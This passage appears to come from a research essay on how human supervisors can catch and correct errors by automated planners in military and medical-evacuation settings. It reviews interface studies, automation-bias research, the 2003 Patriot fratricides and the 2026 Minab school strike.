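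Other wildfire research studies the drones' supervisor. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* describes a simulation designed to test whether one person can safely supervise four aircraft during a wildfire. The researchers tracked the attention of the participants, all certified pilots, with eye trackers and other sensors. At NASA's Ames Research Center, Pradhan, Keeler and colleagues (2024) simulated a software assistant for an operator with several surveillance drones. Both studies use a more realistic task than labelling targets, but watching a fire doesn't involve deciding which of two patients gets the only helicopter.

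Al-Husseini and colleagues suggest that their framework could be adapted for medical evacuation, and its division of work looks like the most useful part to copy. Drones could check landing zones and roads by themselves, because a wasted scouting flight usually loses only a few minutes. The planner could recommend a helicopter and a hospital, and an officer could approve the launch. If a drone then found wires across the landing zone, it could alert the planner and the crew at the same time, without relying on an officer to relay the warning.

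## Which interface designs let people change a plan in time?

A drone can warn a helicopter crew about wires by itself, but when an automated planner has chosen the wrong helicopter, an officer at a screen has to correct it. The officer has to see what the planner has ordered, understand why, predict what will happen, change the part that is wrong and confirm that the crew has received the change, all within the intervention window. If the window is five minutes and the officer takes four to work out why the planner passed over the nearer helicopter, only one minute remains to fix the order.

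The AtomicOrchid approval screen let headquarters edit assignments but showed little about the consequences of an edit. Research on military aircraft and drones has produced more developed designs. Most of these designs put a new plan into effect only after the operator accepts it, which is in-the-loop control. An officer on the loop could use the same displays, but would have a deadline that most of the experiments did not impose.

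### Seeing the plan and the deadline

The German Aerospace Center has designed a cockpit display for a fighter pilot who supervises several drones. Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich (2026), in *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams*, describe a screen with a map, a summary of the current plan and a panel for details. The top line of the summary gives the mission's expected success as a percentage. Below that, one bar shows compliance with the mission's objectives and another shows risk. Icons under each bar stand for its components, such as timing or danger to the drones.

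An icon is light grey when all is well, yellow for a moderate problem and red for a serious one. Clicking the timing icon opens a timeline of every drone's tasks. The design is meant to let a pilot who is busy with something else notice a red icon at once, and look into the cause if there is time. A medevac screen could show one icon per patient in the same way, turning it red when the patient was likely to miss the time limit.

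The percentage at the top is less convincing. In one example, a plan has 60% compliance, 80% risk and a 40% success rate. Ernst and colleagues describe the success rate as the sum of the two measures but give no formula. The numbers fit an average of 60% compliance and 20% safety (100% minus the risk). If that is the formula, a plan that was sure to achieve everything at maximum risk would score 50%, and so would a perfectly safe plan that achieved nothing. Most people would read "50% success" as an even chance of success, which describes neither plan. A medevac display should probably show the patient's arrival time and the danger to the crew separately.

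Fighter pilots helped develop the display, but Ernst and colleagues had not yet tested it with them. In earlier simulator studies of the same style of icon, airline and drone pilots identified abnormal states accurately and found the displays clear. These results are good evidence that people will notice a red icon, but not that they will then pick a better plan.

The officer also needs to know how much time is left to act. *Designing an Interactive Local and Global Decision Support System* (Ryan, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) describes a planner built for the crowded deck of an aircraft carrier, where one person schedules launches, landings, vehicles and crew. Its screen shows the deck from above, a timeline of the next hour for each aircraft, and another timeline for the four catapults and the landing strip. When an aircraft has a fault, its box turns red and moves to the top of the list.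 If the fault is a fuel leak, a vertical red line marks the "point of no return", after which the planner can no longer find a workable schedule. In one example, the operator has slightly more than ten minutes left before this point.

That red line is an intervention window drawn on a screen, and it may be the most useful feature for medevac to copy. An officer with six orders to check could start with the one whose deadline was closest and skip any whose deadline had passed. But the planner will draw the line in the wrong place if its data is wrong, for example if it has the wrong position for a helicopter.

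### Understanding the planner's reasons

In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a model of what an automated system should display about its decisions. They called it the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, set out the model's three levels, which would look like this for a helicopter order:

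- **Level 1, what the planner is doing:** "Helicopter B will collect the patient."
- **Level 2, why:** "This keeps A near the valley, where another casualty is likely."
- **Level 3, what it expects:** "B will deliver the patient in 90 minutes."

The main test was an experiment by Mercado and colleagues (2016), reported in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*. Participants directed unmanned vehicles, and for each mission the software recommended one plan and offered a second as an alternative. Participants also received alerts. Given the information in those alerts, the recommended plan was the right choice in 63% of the missions and the second plan was right in the rest. Each person completed eight missions with level 1 alone, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three.

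According to Barnes and colleagues, participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations and rejected fewer correct ones when the display included reasons. They reported more trust in the software when the display also included predictions. Their workload and response times did not get worse. The result is encouraging, but choosing between two prepared plans is easier than supervising a dispatcher. An officer who doubts a helicopter order may have no second plan, or both plans may rest on the same outdated weather report.

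Wider research mostly agrees. A review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, found signs that supervisors perform better, with no extra workload, when a well-designed display gives the reasons for an action, though the effects vary between tasks. More trust is not always better, because people can trust a system that is wrong. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* describes an experiment by Hussein and colleagues with a simulated drone swarm. Trust based on the swarm's reliability made people rely on it more, while trust based on its transparency increased the number of correct rejections. A command team needs to be good at rejecting bad orders, so transparency's effect on rejections matters more than its effect on trust ratings.

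Reasons are especially useful when they reveal a mistaken assumption. Ryan and colleagues compared their algorithm with rules of thumb they had collected from Navy personnel, running 30 simulated trials of each method in each scenario. In the launch scenario, a catapult failed and the aircraft had to use the others. With the Navy rules, the mission finished sooner and vehicles came too close to each other less often than with the algorithm.

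The algorithm did worse because it treated temporary catapult shutdowns as permanent. When a crew member walking past steps inside a catapult's safety boundary, the catapult shuts down until the person moves on. The algorithm planned as if the catapult no longer existed, while the Navy rules treated the shutdown as brief.

In the landing scenario, one aircraft was leaking fuel, another had a hydraulic fault, and there was only one landing strip. The algorithm's plans were modestly faster than those made with the Navy rules, and vehicles again came too close together less often under the better method. The algorithm handled tight constraints better, but the Navy's experience-based rules worked better when the problem was simple and the algorithm had a fact wrong. These trials compared two planning methods, and Ryan and colleagues had not yet run a full usability study, so it is unclear whether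 an operator would have spotted the missing catapult on the screen and corrected the plan.

### When explanations get too long

Supervisors may have no time to read a full explanation. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) showed five 90-second recordings of search missions to seven people with drone experience, and one of the five to each of 78 online workers. In each video, one or two drones changed their behaviour, for example by flying lower in mist or following a person they had detected, and the screen displayed the reason.

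When two drones acted at once, 64% of the online workers understood both events with only a short label beside each drone, compared with 48% with a detailed explanation box. Median workload was almost the same (86 with the labels and 84.5 with the box). The 78 workers were spread over five videos, so the difference in understanding amounts to a few people. However, Barnes and colleagues report a similar pattern in the Army Research Laboratory's convoy simulations, where short explanations made people less likely to follow bad route suggestions and unnecessary information hurt their performance.

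Explanations also didn't stop people from accepting the drones' mistakes. When a drone mistook an object for a person, the online workers had an accurate picture of 23% of the situation, compared with 62.5% when a drone correctly reported mist. Five of the seven experts accepted the false sighting. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse. Their experiment can't establish that, because nobody watched the same mistake without an explanation.

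Another weakness of their design is that it opened the detailed box only when a drone had low confidence in its decision, so a drone that was confident and wrong gave the supervisor the least evidence to check. A medevac screen should avoid this. If a dispatch planner is relying on an old weather report, the officer would find the report's age more useful than the planner's confidence.

### Predicting what will happen

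Research on showing uncertainty has produced mixed results. In a follow-up to Mercado's experiment, Stowers and colleagues added uncertainty information to the display. Participants became more accurate, particularly at rejecting wrong recommendations, but their trust did not rise significantly. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) also reports better performance, although the interface seemed to become harder to use. For a small robot that accompanies an infantry squad, uncertainty information brought no advantage when the display already included predictions. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) found that showing the automation's confidence did not make people more accurate.

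These studies used different tasks and displays, so they may not conflict. Their results may differ because a bare confidence figure gives the supervisor nothing to check. A supervisor who sees "70% confident" cannot tell whether the road might be blocked or the hospital might be full. If the display instead reads "Road not checked since 09:00", the supervisor knows whom to call.

Displays can also help operators predict results by letting them compare plans. When a new missile site threatens the current plan, the German display puts two alternatives beside it, with the same bars and icons for each, and draws both on the map in different colours. The carrier planner gives each aircraft a timeline split lengthwise, with the current schedule above the proposed one. It also uses four triangles to summarise the effect on airborne aircraft, aircraft on deck, crew and support vehicles. A small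 green triangle means the group does better under the new plan, and a large red one means it does worse. On a medevac screen, the groups could be urgent, priority and routine patients. This would have made it obvious that Jenkins's planner was helping urgent patients by refusing most of the others.

*Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, 2012) describes an MIT system that lets an operator test a change before accepting it. The operator drags an unassigned task into a triangle in the middle of the screen. The planner tries to fit the task in and displays the result between the current plan and its own proposal. Sometimes there are too few vehicles to add the task without dropping another. To avoid constant interruptions, the system alerts the operator to a new plan only if it scores at least 5% better than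 the current one.

### Changing the planner's goals

Clare and colleagues used this system to test whether operators benefit from changing the planner's priorities. Thirty students and researchers, only one of whom had military experience, each supervised four unmanned vehicles: two aircraft, a boat and an armed aircraft. The vehicles searched for ten hidden targets, tracked the ones they found and destroyed hostile ones when the operator approved.

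The planner could pursue five goals: covering a wide area, searching places the operator had chosen, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. Ten participants had a planner with fixed goals, another ten could select one goal at a time, and the last ten could select any combination. A selected goal received a weight of 1 and the others 0.05. Destroying targets received a weight of zero when it was not selected, so that the planner could not arrange an attack the operator hadn't asked for. Everyone completed two 20-minute missions, and the orders changed every five minutes in one of them.

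The three groups did about equally well at searching for, tracking and destroying targets. People who could combine goals had better situation awareness on some measures. They answered questions about the mission more accurately than the one-goal group, and they were better than the fixed-goal group at correcting target labels after new intelligence arrived. They also rated their own performance and confidence highest. Being able to combine goals did not measurably increase workload, and at some points in the mission with changing orders, these people replied to messages faster.

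Choosing one goal at a time worked less well. Participants limited to one goal changed it an average of 28.3 times, compared with 12.4 times for those who could combine goals. Real orders often contain several goals, such as tracking every target while saving fuel, so the one-goal group had to keep switching. Three of its members destroyed a target while their orders forbade it, and nobody in the other groups did. Three people are too few to prove much, but each extra change is another chance to leave the planner on the wrong setting. The restriction helped when the orders had only one priority. In the first five minutes of the changing mission, when participants had to find as many targets as possible, the one-goal group found the most.

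A command team almost always has mixed goals, so it should be able to combine them. If the team thought a planner was refusing too many priority patients, it could raise the weight given to those patients once instead of correcting each order. But changing goals doesn't give an operator full control. One participant who could combine goals still wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things."

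It is also hard to tell whether a person's changes improve a plan, because the answer depends on whose goals count. Clare and colleagues describe an earlier study in which six people planned drone missions. The plans with the best times and target values came from a version that did not let people change the weights. Afterwards, the participants said they had also considered risk, which those two measures left out.

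### Delegating a task to a group

Changing goals affects every order at once, so it is a poor way to correct a single order. Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte (2021), in *Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns for human delegation*, tested a way for fighter pilots to assign individual tasks in as much or as little detail as they liked. A pilot could assign a task to the whole team or to a particular drone, place it at a specific position in that drone's task list, or set a fixed time for it. The software filled in whatever the pilot left unspecified and delayed any later tasks that depended on the new one.

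The medevac equivalents would be "somebody collect this patient", "helicopter B should go", "B should go after its current mission" and "B should go at 14:30". An officer who knew only that the patient needed collecting could use the first, while one who also knew that B's crew had just refuelled could ask for B.

Eight German Air Force pilots tested the system in simulated missions, some with the planner and some with manual planning. Assigning a task took 0.9 seconds less on average with the planner. This figure probably understates the benefit because it excludes assignments that took more than 20 seconds, most of which came from manual planning. The planner helped most when a new task affected others in the plan. For complex situations, giving one task to the team was 9.5 seconds faster than assigning each drone by hand, and the pilots chose it 81% of the time.

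The software split these team tasks into 105 smaller ones, and pilots moved nine of them to a different vehicle. The planner had given all nine to the pilots' own aircraft, and the three pilots involved didn't want to do them. Heilemann and colleagues read too much into these changes when they take them as a sign that pilots can identify and correct the planner's wrong decisions. People will quickly notice an unwelcome job for themselves, but they may be much slower to notice that the software has sent the wrong drone somewhere else. Heilemann and colleagues accept that future tests should include more failures by the planner, and that even this kind of delegation may take too long in urgent situations.

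### Planning together

In mixed-initiative planning, a person and the software can each propose, change or finish parts of the plan. Strenzke built such a planner at the Bundeswehr University Munich for a helicopter commander who also directs three drones (*Cooperation of Human and Artificial Intelligence on the Planning and Execution*, 2019). The helicopter carries troops into hostile territory, and the drones scout the route and landing sites ahead of it.

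The commander enters drone tasks on a map, and the planner works out how the rest of the plan might look. It suggests necessary tasks that are missing, but doesn't flag a task just because another would score better. This suits how the pilots worked, since they generally preferred to enter incomplete plans and concentrate on the important decisions, such as which landing site to use.

Eight German Army helicopter pilots, averaging 1,815 flying hours, each commanded one simulated mission with the assistant and one without it. Each mission included a new transport task and could include a threat at a landing site. The assistant had no significant effect on how well the drones scouted the helicopter's route, but pilots reported less time pressure with it (8.3%) than without it (13.7%). They also knew more about what the drones were doing and would do next, although they already knew most of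 this without the assistant.

Even these modest benefits are uncertain. The missions with the assistant were all set in southern Germany and those without it in the north, and the system that helped the other pilot in the cockpit also worked differently in the two sets of missions. Either difference could have influenced the results. Software faults disrupted the first four pilots' sessions, so some of the ratings come only from the last four.

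Pilots liked small suggestions better than complete plans. When they rated how much sense the suggestions made on a scale from −3 to +3, those for a single task averaged 1.7 and complete plans averaged 0.3, with widely varying ratings for complete plans. Some complete plans contained strange detours. In one failure, the planner had the soldiers march to their destination without boarding the helicopter. This was valid under the planner's rules, which did not limit how far soldiers could walk, but the pilots had no way of knowing why it happened.

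The planner's plans also scored much better when it ignored the pilot's choices. But the score was based on the helicopter taking the main route, so the planner sent as many drones there as possible. Pilots usually sent two drones along the main route and one along an alternative in case the main route was dangerous. The score did not include the value of this sensible precaution.

Strenzke found that pilots' trust varied a lot, with some rejecting most suggestions, even helpful ones, and others accepting poor ones. The pilots agreed more closely on how long they would wait for a plan. The average was 113 seconds before the mission and 73 seconds for a new plan over friendly territory, but only about 35 seconds over hostile territory. A planner that needs a minute to recalculate after every edit would therefore be too slow for them over hostile territory.

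### Confirming that the change took effect

The carrier planner never breaks hard limits such as fuel, but it treats the timings an operator requests as preferences and gets as close to them as it can. An operator who changes a launch time and presses "accept" might therefore believe that the aircraft will launch ten minutes later when its time has hardly moved. To prevent this, Ryan and colleagues were changing the screen to highlight any request that the planner had not satisfied.

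Quick feedback may also help people correct their own mistakes. In the fighter experiment, pilots made three errors when planning manually and took about 180 seconds on average to find and correct them. With the planner, which flagged the conflict directly, they made two errors and took about 20 seconds. These averages are unreliable because they come from only five errors, but 180 seconds would use up more than half of a five-minute intervention window.

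A clear alarm for a failed command seems to work. One of Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's videos showed a drone that had failed to carry out a command to return. Its status changed to "Needs Human Control" and an icon of a handheld controller blinked. Six of the seven experts noticed the problem and said they would have taken over.

In a medevac system, the planner may accept a change that never reaches the helicopter, or the crew may receive it and be unable to comply. The screen should therefore show separately whether the system has sent an order, whether it has reached the aircraft and whether the crew has accepted it. None of these experiments included a crew that could miss or misunderstand a message, so they can't show how often officers would overlook a missing reply.

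### Who is in charge when control shifts?

An officer who can manage all these steps for six orders an hour may not manage them for thirty. Some designers therefore want the division of work to depend on workload. Barnes and colleagues distinguish adaptive systems, in which software takes over tasks when it detects an overload or an emergency, from adjustable ones, in which the person decides when to hand tasks over. In an adaptive system, the planner could normally wait for approval of every ambulance move but start ordering moves without approval when more than five were waiting. This would shorten the queue when delays were becoming dangerous.

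The main objection is that people may lose track of who is in charge. Suppose an officer sees a doubtful ambulance order and leaves it until later, believing that it can't go out without approval. When the queue reaches six, the planner starts sending orders by itself, and the ambulance leaves. The opposite mistake could be worse. If the queue shrinks and the planner goes back to waiting for approval, but the officer thinks it is still sending orders by itself, patients are left waiting because nobody approves their ambulances.

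Barnes and colleagues propose that the operator and the software follow an agreement, made before the mission, about whose decision takes precedence. In their example, an operator can override a missile defence system until a critical time limit, after which the system acts automatically. That rule is easy to remember because it is the same for every missile. A rule that depends on a computer's estimate of how tired or busy the operator is could take effect at any moment, and the operator would be least likely to notice when overloaded.

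There is still little evidence about how well shifting tasks between people and machines works in command teams. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, by Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, describes a simulation called STAR-SKY for studying when to make these shifts according to workload, fatigue, trust and other factors, but it reports only initial data from a pilot study.

For now, an adjustable system seems the safer choice for medevac. The screen could suggest handing ambulance moves over to the software when the queue gets long, and a member of the command team would decide. It would also label each order either "waiting for you" or "goes at 14:06 unless you stop it". The pilots in the Munich experiments differed widely in how far they trusted the software and how much detail they wanted to control, which is another reason to leave the choice to people.

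### A screen for two helicopters

In the earlier two-helicopter calculation, the planner sends helicopter B to transfer a stabilised patient and keeps helicopter A, which could do the transfer sooner, for a possible new casualty. Suppose the planner issues the order at 14:00, and B is due to take off at 14:06 and reach the patient at 14:45. The commander has authorised such flights in advance, so the order stands unless the officer intervenes. The following is an invented example of a screen for this order.

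| Part of the screen | What the officer reads |
|---|---|
| Order | B collects the patient. Take-off 14:06, arrival at hospital 15:30. |
| Reason | Keeps A free for a new casualty. Forecast: 6 chances in 10. |
| If B goes | Patient arrives at 15:30. A new casualty would reach hospital in 45 minutes. |
| If A goes | Patient arrives at 15:00. A new casualty would reach hospital in 80 minutes. |
| What would change the choice | A is better if the chance of a new casualty is below about 2 in 10. |
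| Age of the data | Helicopter positions: 1 minute. Casualty forecast: 20 minutes. Hospital capacity: 2 hours 45 minutes (in red). |
| Deadlines | To keep B on the ground: 14:04. To get the patient there sooner with A: 14:28. |

One question appears below this: "Do you know anything that changes the chance of a new casualty?" The officer can ignore it, enter a new estimate, or choose "switch to A", "hold B" or "change hospital". Each choice shows a preview before it takes effect, so the officer can see whether a new estimate is low enough to make A the better option.

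The officer has two deadlines, depending on what they want to change. Both allow two minutes for the crew to receive a message and act on it. After 14:04 the officer can no longer stop B from taking off, but B can still turn back. If A started at 14:30, it would deliver the patient at 15:30, the same time as B, so switching to A after 14:28 would not help the patient.

The case for switching gets weaker before then. The threshold below which A is the better choice falls from about 22% at 14:00 to about 19% at 14:10 and about 13% at 14:20, because A's head start is shrinking. This assumes that B could turn back and be just as ready for a new casualty, which is optimistic. An officer who puts the chance at 15% should switch at 14:00 but let B continue at 14:20. Few people could work this out under pressure, so the screen should update the threshold every minute.

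If the officer switches to A, the system sends A its order first and tells B to stop only after A's crew accepts. If A's crew doesn't reply by the deadline, B continues, so the patient is never left without a helicopter. Like any manual change, the switch stays in force until the officer releases it. The system also adds the officer's new estimate to the casualty forecast it uses for later orders.

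## Why do supervisors miss the machine's errors?

Deadlines and warnings help only if the officer looks at them, doubts the order and has some way to check it. Supervisors fail to do this for four main reasons: they lose track of the situation during long monitoring, they trust the machine too readily, they run out of time, or they have no information except what the machine displays. Each problem needs a different remedy. For example, a well-rested officer still can't spot a wrong hospital record without another source to check it against.

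### Losing track while watching

In the 1940s the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines late in a watch. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small steps and occasionally made a double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that, although the task was no harder.

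In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked people to fly a simple simulator by hand while software monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. When the software's reliability kept changing, people caught about 82% of the faults it missed. When its reliability stayed constant, they caught about 33%. People who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all of them, so the faults were easy to see. Those who were also flying had learned that they could usually leave the gauges to the software.

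An evacuation officer with two phones ringing is in much the same position, and the planner's errors may be rarer. If two requests came in an hour, as in Jenkins's main scenario, and one order in 200 were seriously wrong, an error would occur about once every eight 12-hour shifts. Few people could read every order as though it might be the wrong one. Airports have the same problem with X-ray screeners, and address it by inserting fake images of weapons into scans of real bags. A medevac system could similarly test its officers with false orders, but software would have to stop those orders from reaching a crew.

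People who have only been watching also find it harder to take over. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions with an advisory system, at levels of automation from none to full, and then made the system fail. Those who had worked under full automation then took longer to decide without it. They had noticed the same facts as the others but understood less of what they meant. Both effects were smaller among people who had kept part of the decision for themselves.

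Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) points out that the loop Endsley and Kiris had in mind is mainly a flow of information. An officer with a working stop button can still be outside it. A command team could guard against this by dispatching helicopters by hand for part of each quiet day, when using the nearest-helicopter rule does little harm.

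### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias, which may explain some of the hasty approvals in AtomicOrchid, takes two forms. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's wrong advice.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) tested people in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer that warned them of events they needed to respond to, and others had only the gauges. When the computer failed to give a warning, the people using it responded to 59% of the events, compared with 97% for people with only the gauges. When it gave wrong advice, people followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it and they knew the gauges were reliable.

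Those participants were students. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to find out who is most at risk in a military setting. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a suggestion, described as coming from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random.

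People changed 23% of their answers overall. After AI advice, the predicted share was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for people with some, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI but not enough to recognise its limits.

The curve is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. In the untimed practice rounds, participants identified only 53% of the aircraft correctly, when guessing would get 50%. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to take advice from a system that might be better. The switching rate also includes people who changed from a wrong answer to a right one, so the experiment shows who tends to follow AI advice, whether or not the advice is right.

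A later study is more useful because it separates good advice from bad. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education who did the same task in the earlier survey. It looks at the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. When the AI advice was wrong, an estimated 8.3% of cadets' responses followed it, compared with 18.2% of civilians'. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the source of the advice had been extensively tested (8.5%) as when testing was still going on (4.6%). Civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

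This is encouraging for armies, but it doesn't show that military training made the difference. The civilians took part in 2022, and the cadets took part in 2025 for course credit. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% correct during practice, though the gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for this.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make excessive distrust far more common than excessive trust. That figure is probably much too high, because the method seems to count people as rejecting the advice when they were already right and kept their answer. The number of trials used equals the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice agreed with the person's first answer.

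Neither survey tested errors of omission. This is the bigger gap for an officer on the loop, whose typical failure is to do nothing. Skitka's older experiment is closer to the officer's situation.

A more accurate planner could lead supervisors to miss a larger share of its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Total errors can still fall. If a planner gets 10% of its orders wrong and the officer misses 20% of those, 2% of orders go out wrong. If a new version gets 2% wrong and the officer, now relaxed, misses 70% of those, 1.4% go out wrong. Patients are better off, but the officer is catching far fewer errors.

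### One minute to decide

The Patriot is a US air-defence system that tracks objects in the sky and classifies them by features such as speed and flight path. In one mode the crew has to order each launch, and in another the system fires by itself unless the crew stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and its crew saw the missile symbol coming straight at them. They sent the radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

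The inquiry found several causes. The criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types in use worldwide. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown them a friendly aircraft was returning. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

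On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Nathan White. This time the software reported a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the unit had kept its launchers on standby as a precaution since the first accident. An officer ordered the crew to bring them to "ready", intending only to prepare for a possible launch. But the system was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. A ballistic missile leaves a crew a few minutes at most to intervene, and the order used up whatever time remained.

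The first crew approved a launch, while the second had a system that could fire by itself, and both arrangements failed because of a wrong classification. Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in the automated aid and continued because crews relied on the automatic settings by default.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance and criticised its identification equipment, the lack of a shared air picture and the heavy reliance on automatic operation. It noted that the Patriots had engaged nine ballistic missiles during a campaign with about 41,000 friendly flights. With so many friendly flights and so few missiles, even a very accurate classifier is dangerous. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside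 the nine real missiles, and nearly a third of the apparent missiles on the screen would be friendly aircraft. A crew that had trained mainly on missile attacks would expect almost no false alarms.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who spent years studying the system, argued that crews needed much deeper expertise to supervise it, because drilling them in set procedures did not prepare them to recognise when the software was wrong. Expertise would help, but telling crews to be more sceptical could lead them to reject the software when it is right. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

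With only a minute to decide, people can do little more than accept or reject what they see. Most evacuation orders allow more time, and a commander can recall a helicopter but not a missile. The broken communications link is a closer parallel to medevac, because an officer who has lost contact with the hospitals can rely only on the planner's data.

### When every source agrees

More sources help only if they can be wrong independently of each other. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon twenty hours into a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. The snipers reported movement and the machine-gun team confirmed it, so Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong place and wounded two Rangers.

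No AI was involved. Three sources agreed, but everyone knew about the intercepts, so the snipers and gunners may have been expecting the enemy. If so, the platoon had less evidence than three independent sources would have given it. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between sensors might have changed the outcome, but opposes any system that would make the lethal decision itself.

An evacuation screen can create the same false agreement. The planner's order, the map and the predicted arrival time may all indicate that a hospital can take the patient because all three use the same database entry. An officer who compares them with each other does not verify that entry. A phone call to the hospital is an independent check, and so is a drone's picture of the landing zone.

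### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, at least one US missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, according to Associated Press (2026). Amnesty International counts 156 dead, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed. The school stood next to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base. Satellite images show that it was part of the same compound in 2013 but had its own fence and entrance by 2016.

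The US government has not formally accepted blame. O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Most of what the public knows about the cause therefore comes from unnamed officials.

Accounts of the Minab school strike agree that the targeting record was out of date. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (The New Indian Express) reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but entered them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Three sources told CNN that the databases carried warnings that some Iranian records were old and needed review, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency" (Straight Arrow News, *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit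 Iranian school*). Staff had updated the records of mobile and more threatening targets first and fixed sites last, according to Aydogan (2026) in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*.

The role of AI is harder to establish. The US military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose and rank targets. In March, former military officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed the people who compiled the target data, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found heavy dependence on AI to be one of the causes. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* cited officials who said that some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent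 intelligence.

Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for finding flaws in it, and that nothing shows its software caused the mistake. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, has said that humans keep the final authority over what to strike. A White House official told CNN that the investigation was continuing and that the United States does not target civilians.

These accounts can both be true, because reliance on the software could have mattered even if it didn't choose the school. If the officials and Palantir are both right, the staff thought Maven was checking for old records, while Palantir considered that the staff's job. That would be an error of omission, in which people took the lack of an alarm to mean that nothing was wrong. Palantir built tools to re-check the underlying intelligence after the strike, according to a source cited by Bloomberg.

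Maven also included Anthropic's Claude model. Albergotti describes its role as summarising documents, while Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that it ranked targets and drafted legal justifications. Neither account shows that Claude had any part in selecting the school.

The Minab strike is mainly a case of human approval. Former military leaders told Albergotti that the base would have been a deliberate target, which people choose in advance and military lawyers can scrutinise. Reviewers would have checked it again in the last day or two before the strike. The strike didn't involve a person supervising a machine that could fire by itself, so it can't be used to compare on-the-loop control with approval. It does count against the belief that approval is enough, because the people approving a target at each stage can all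 rely on the same wrong record.

The case CNN reported also exposes a weakness in the example screen for two helicopters, which shows the age of old hospital data in red. If CNN's sources are right, commanders in a hurry went ahead despite warnings about old data. A medevac planner could go further and block the use of a hospital's capacity figure after, say, two hours unless somebody confirmed it. That would require a phone call and sometimes delay the trip by a few minutes, so the rule should apply only to facts that, if wrong, could make the whole trip useless.

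### Is a nominal supervisor worse than none?

Critics argue that a human supervisor in name only can do harm by making a bad system look safe. Wilson and colleagues call this "humanwashing", after greenwashing, and object that phrases such as "human in the loop" give almost no information about what the person can see or change. They draw on Ben Green's 2022 critique of government algorithms. Green argues that oversight policies assume, without evidence, that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that these policies let agencies adopt flawed systems and avoid responsibility for the harm.

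Wilson and colleagues also cite Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues' review of more than a hundred experiments, which found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, and combinations did worse when the AI was better than the people.

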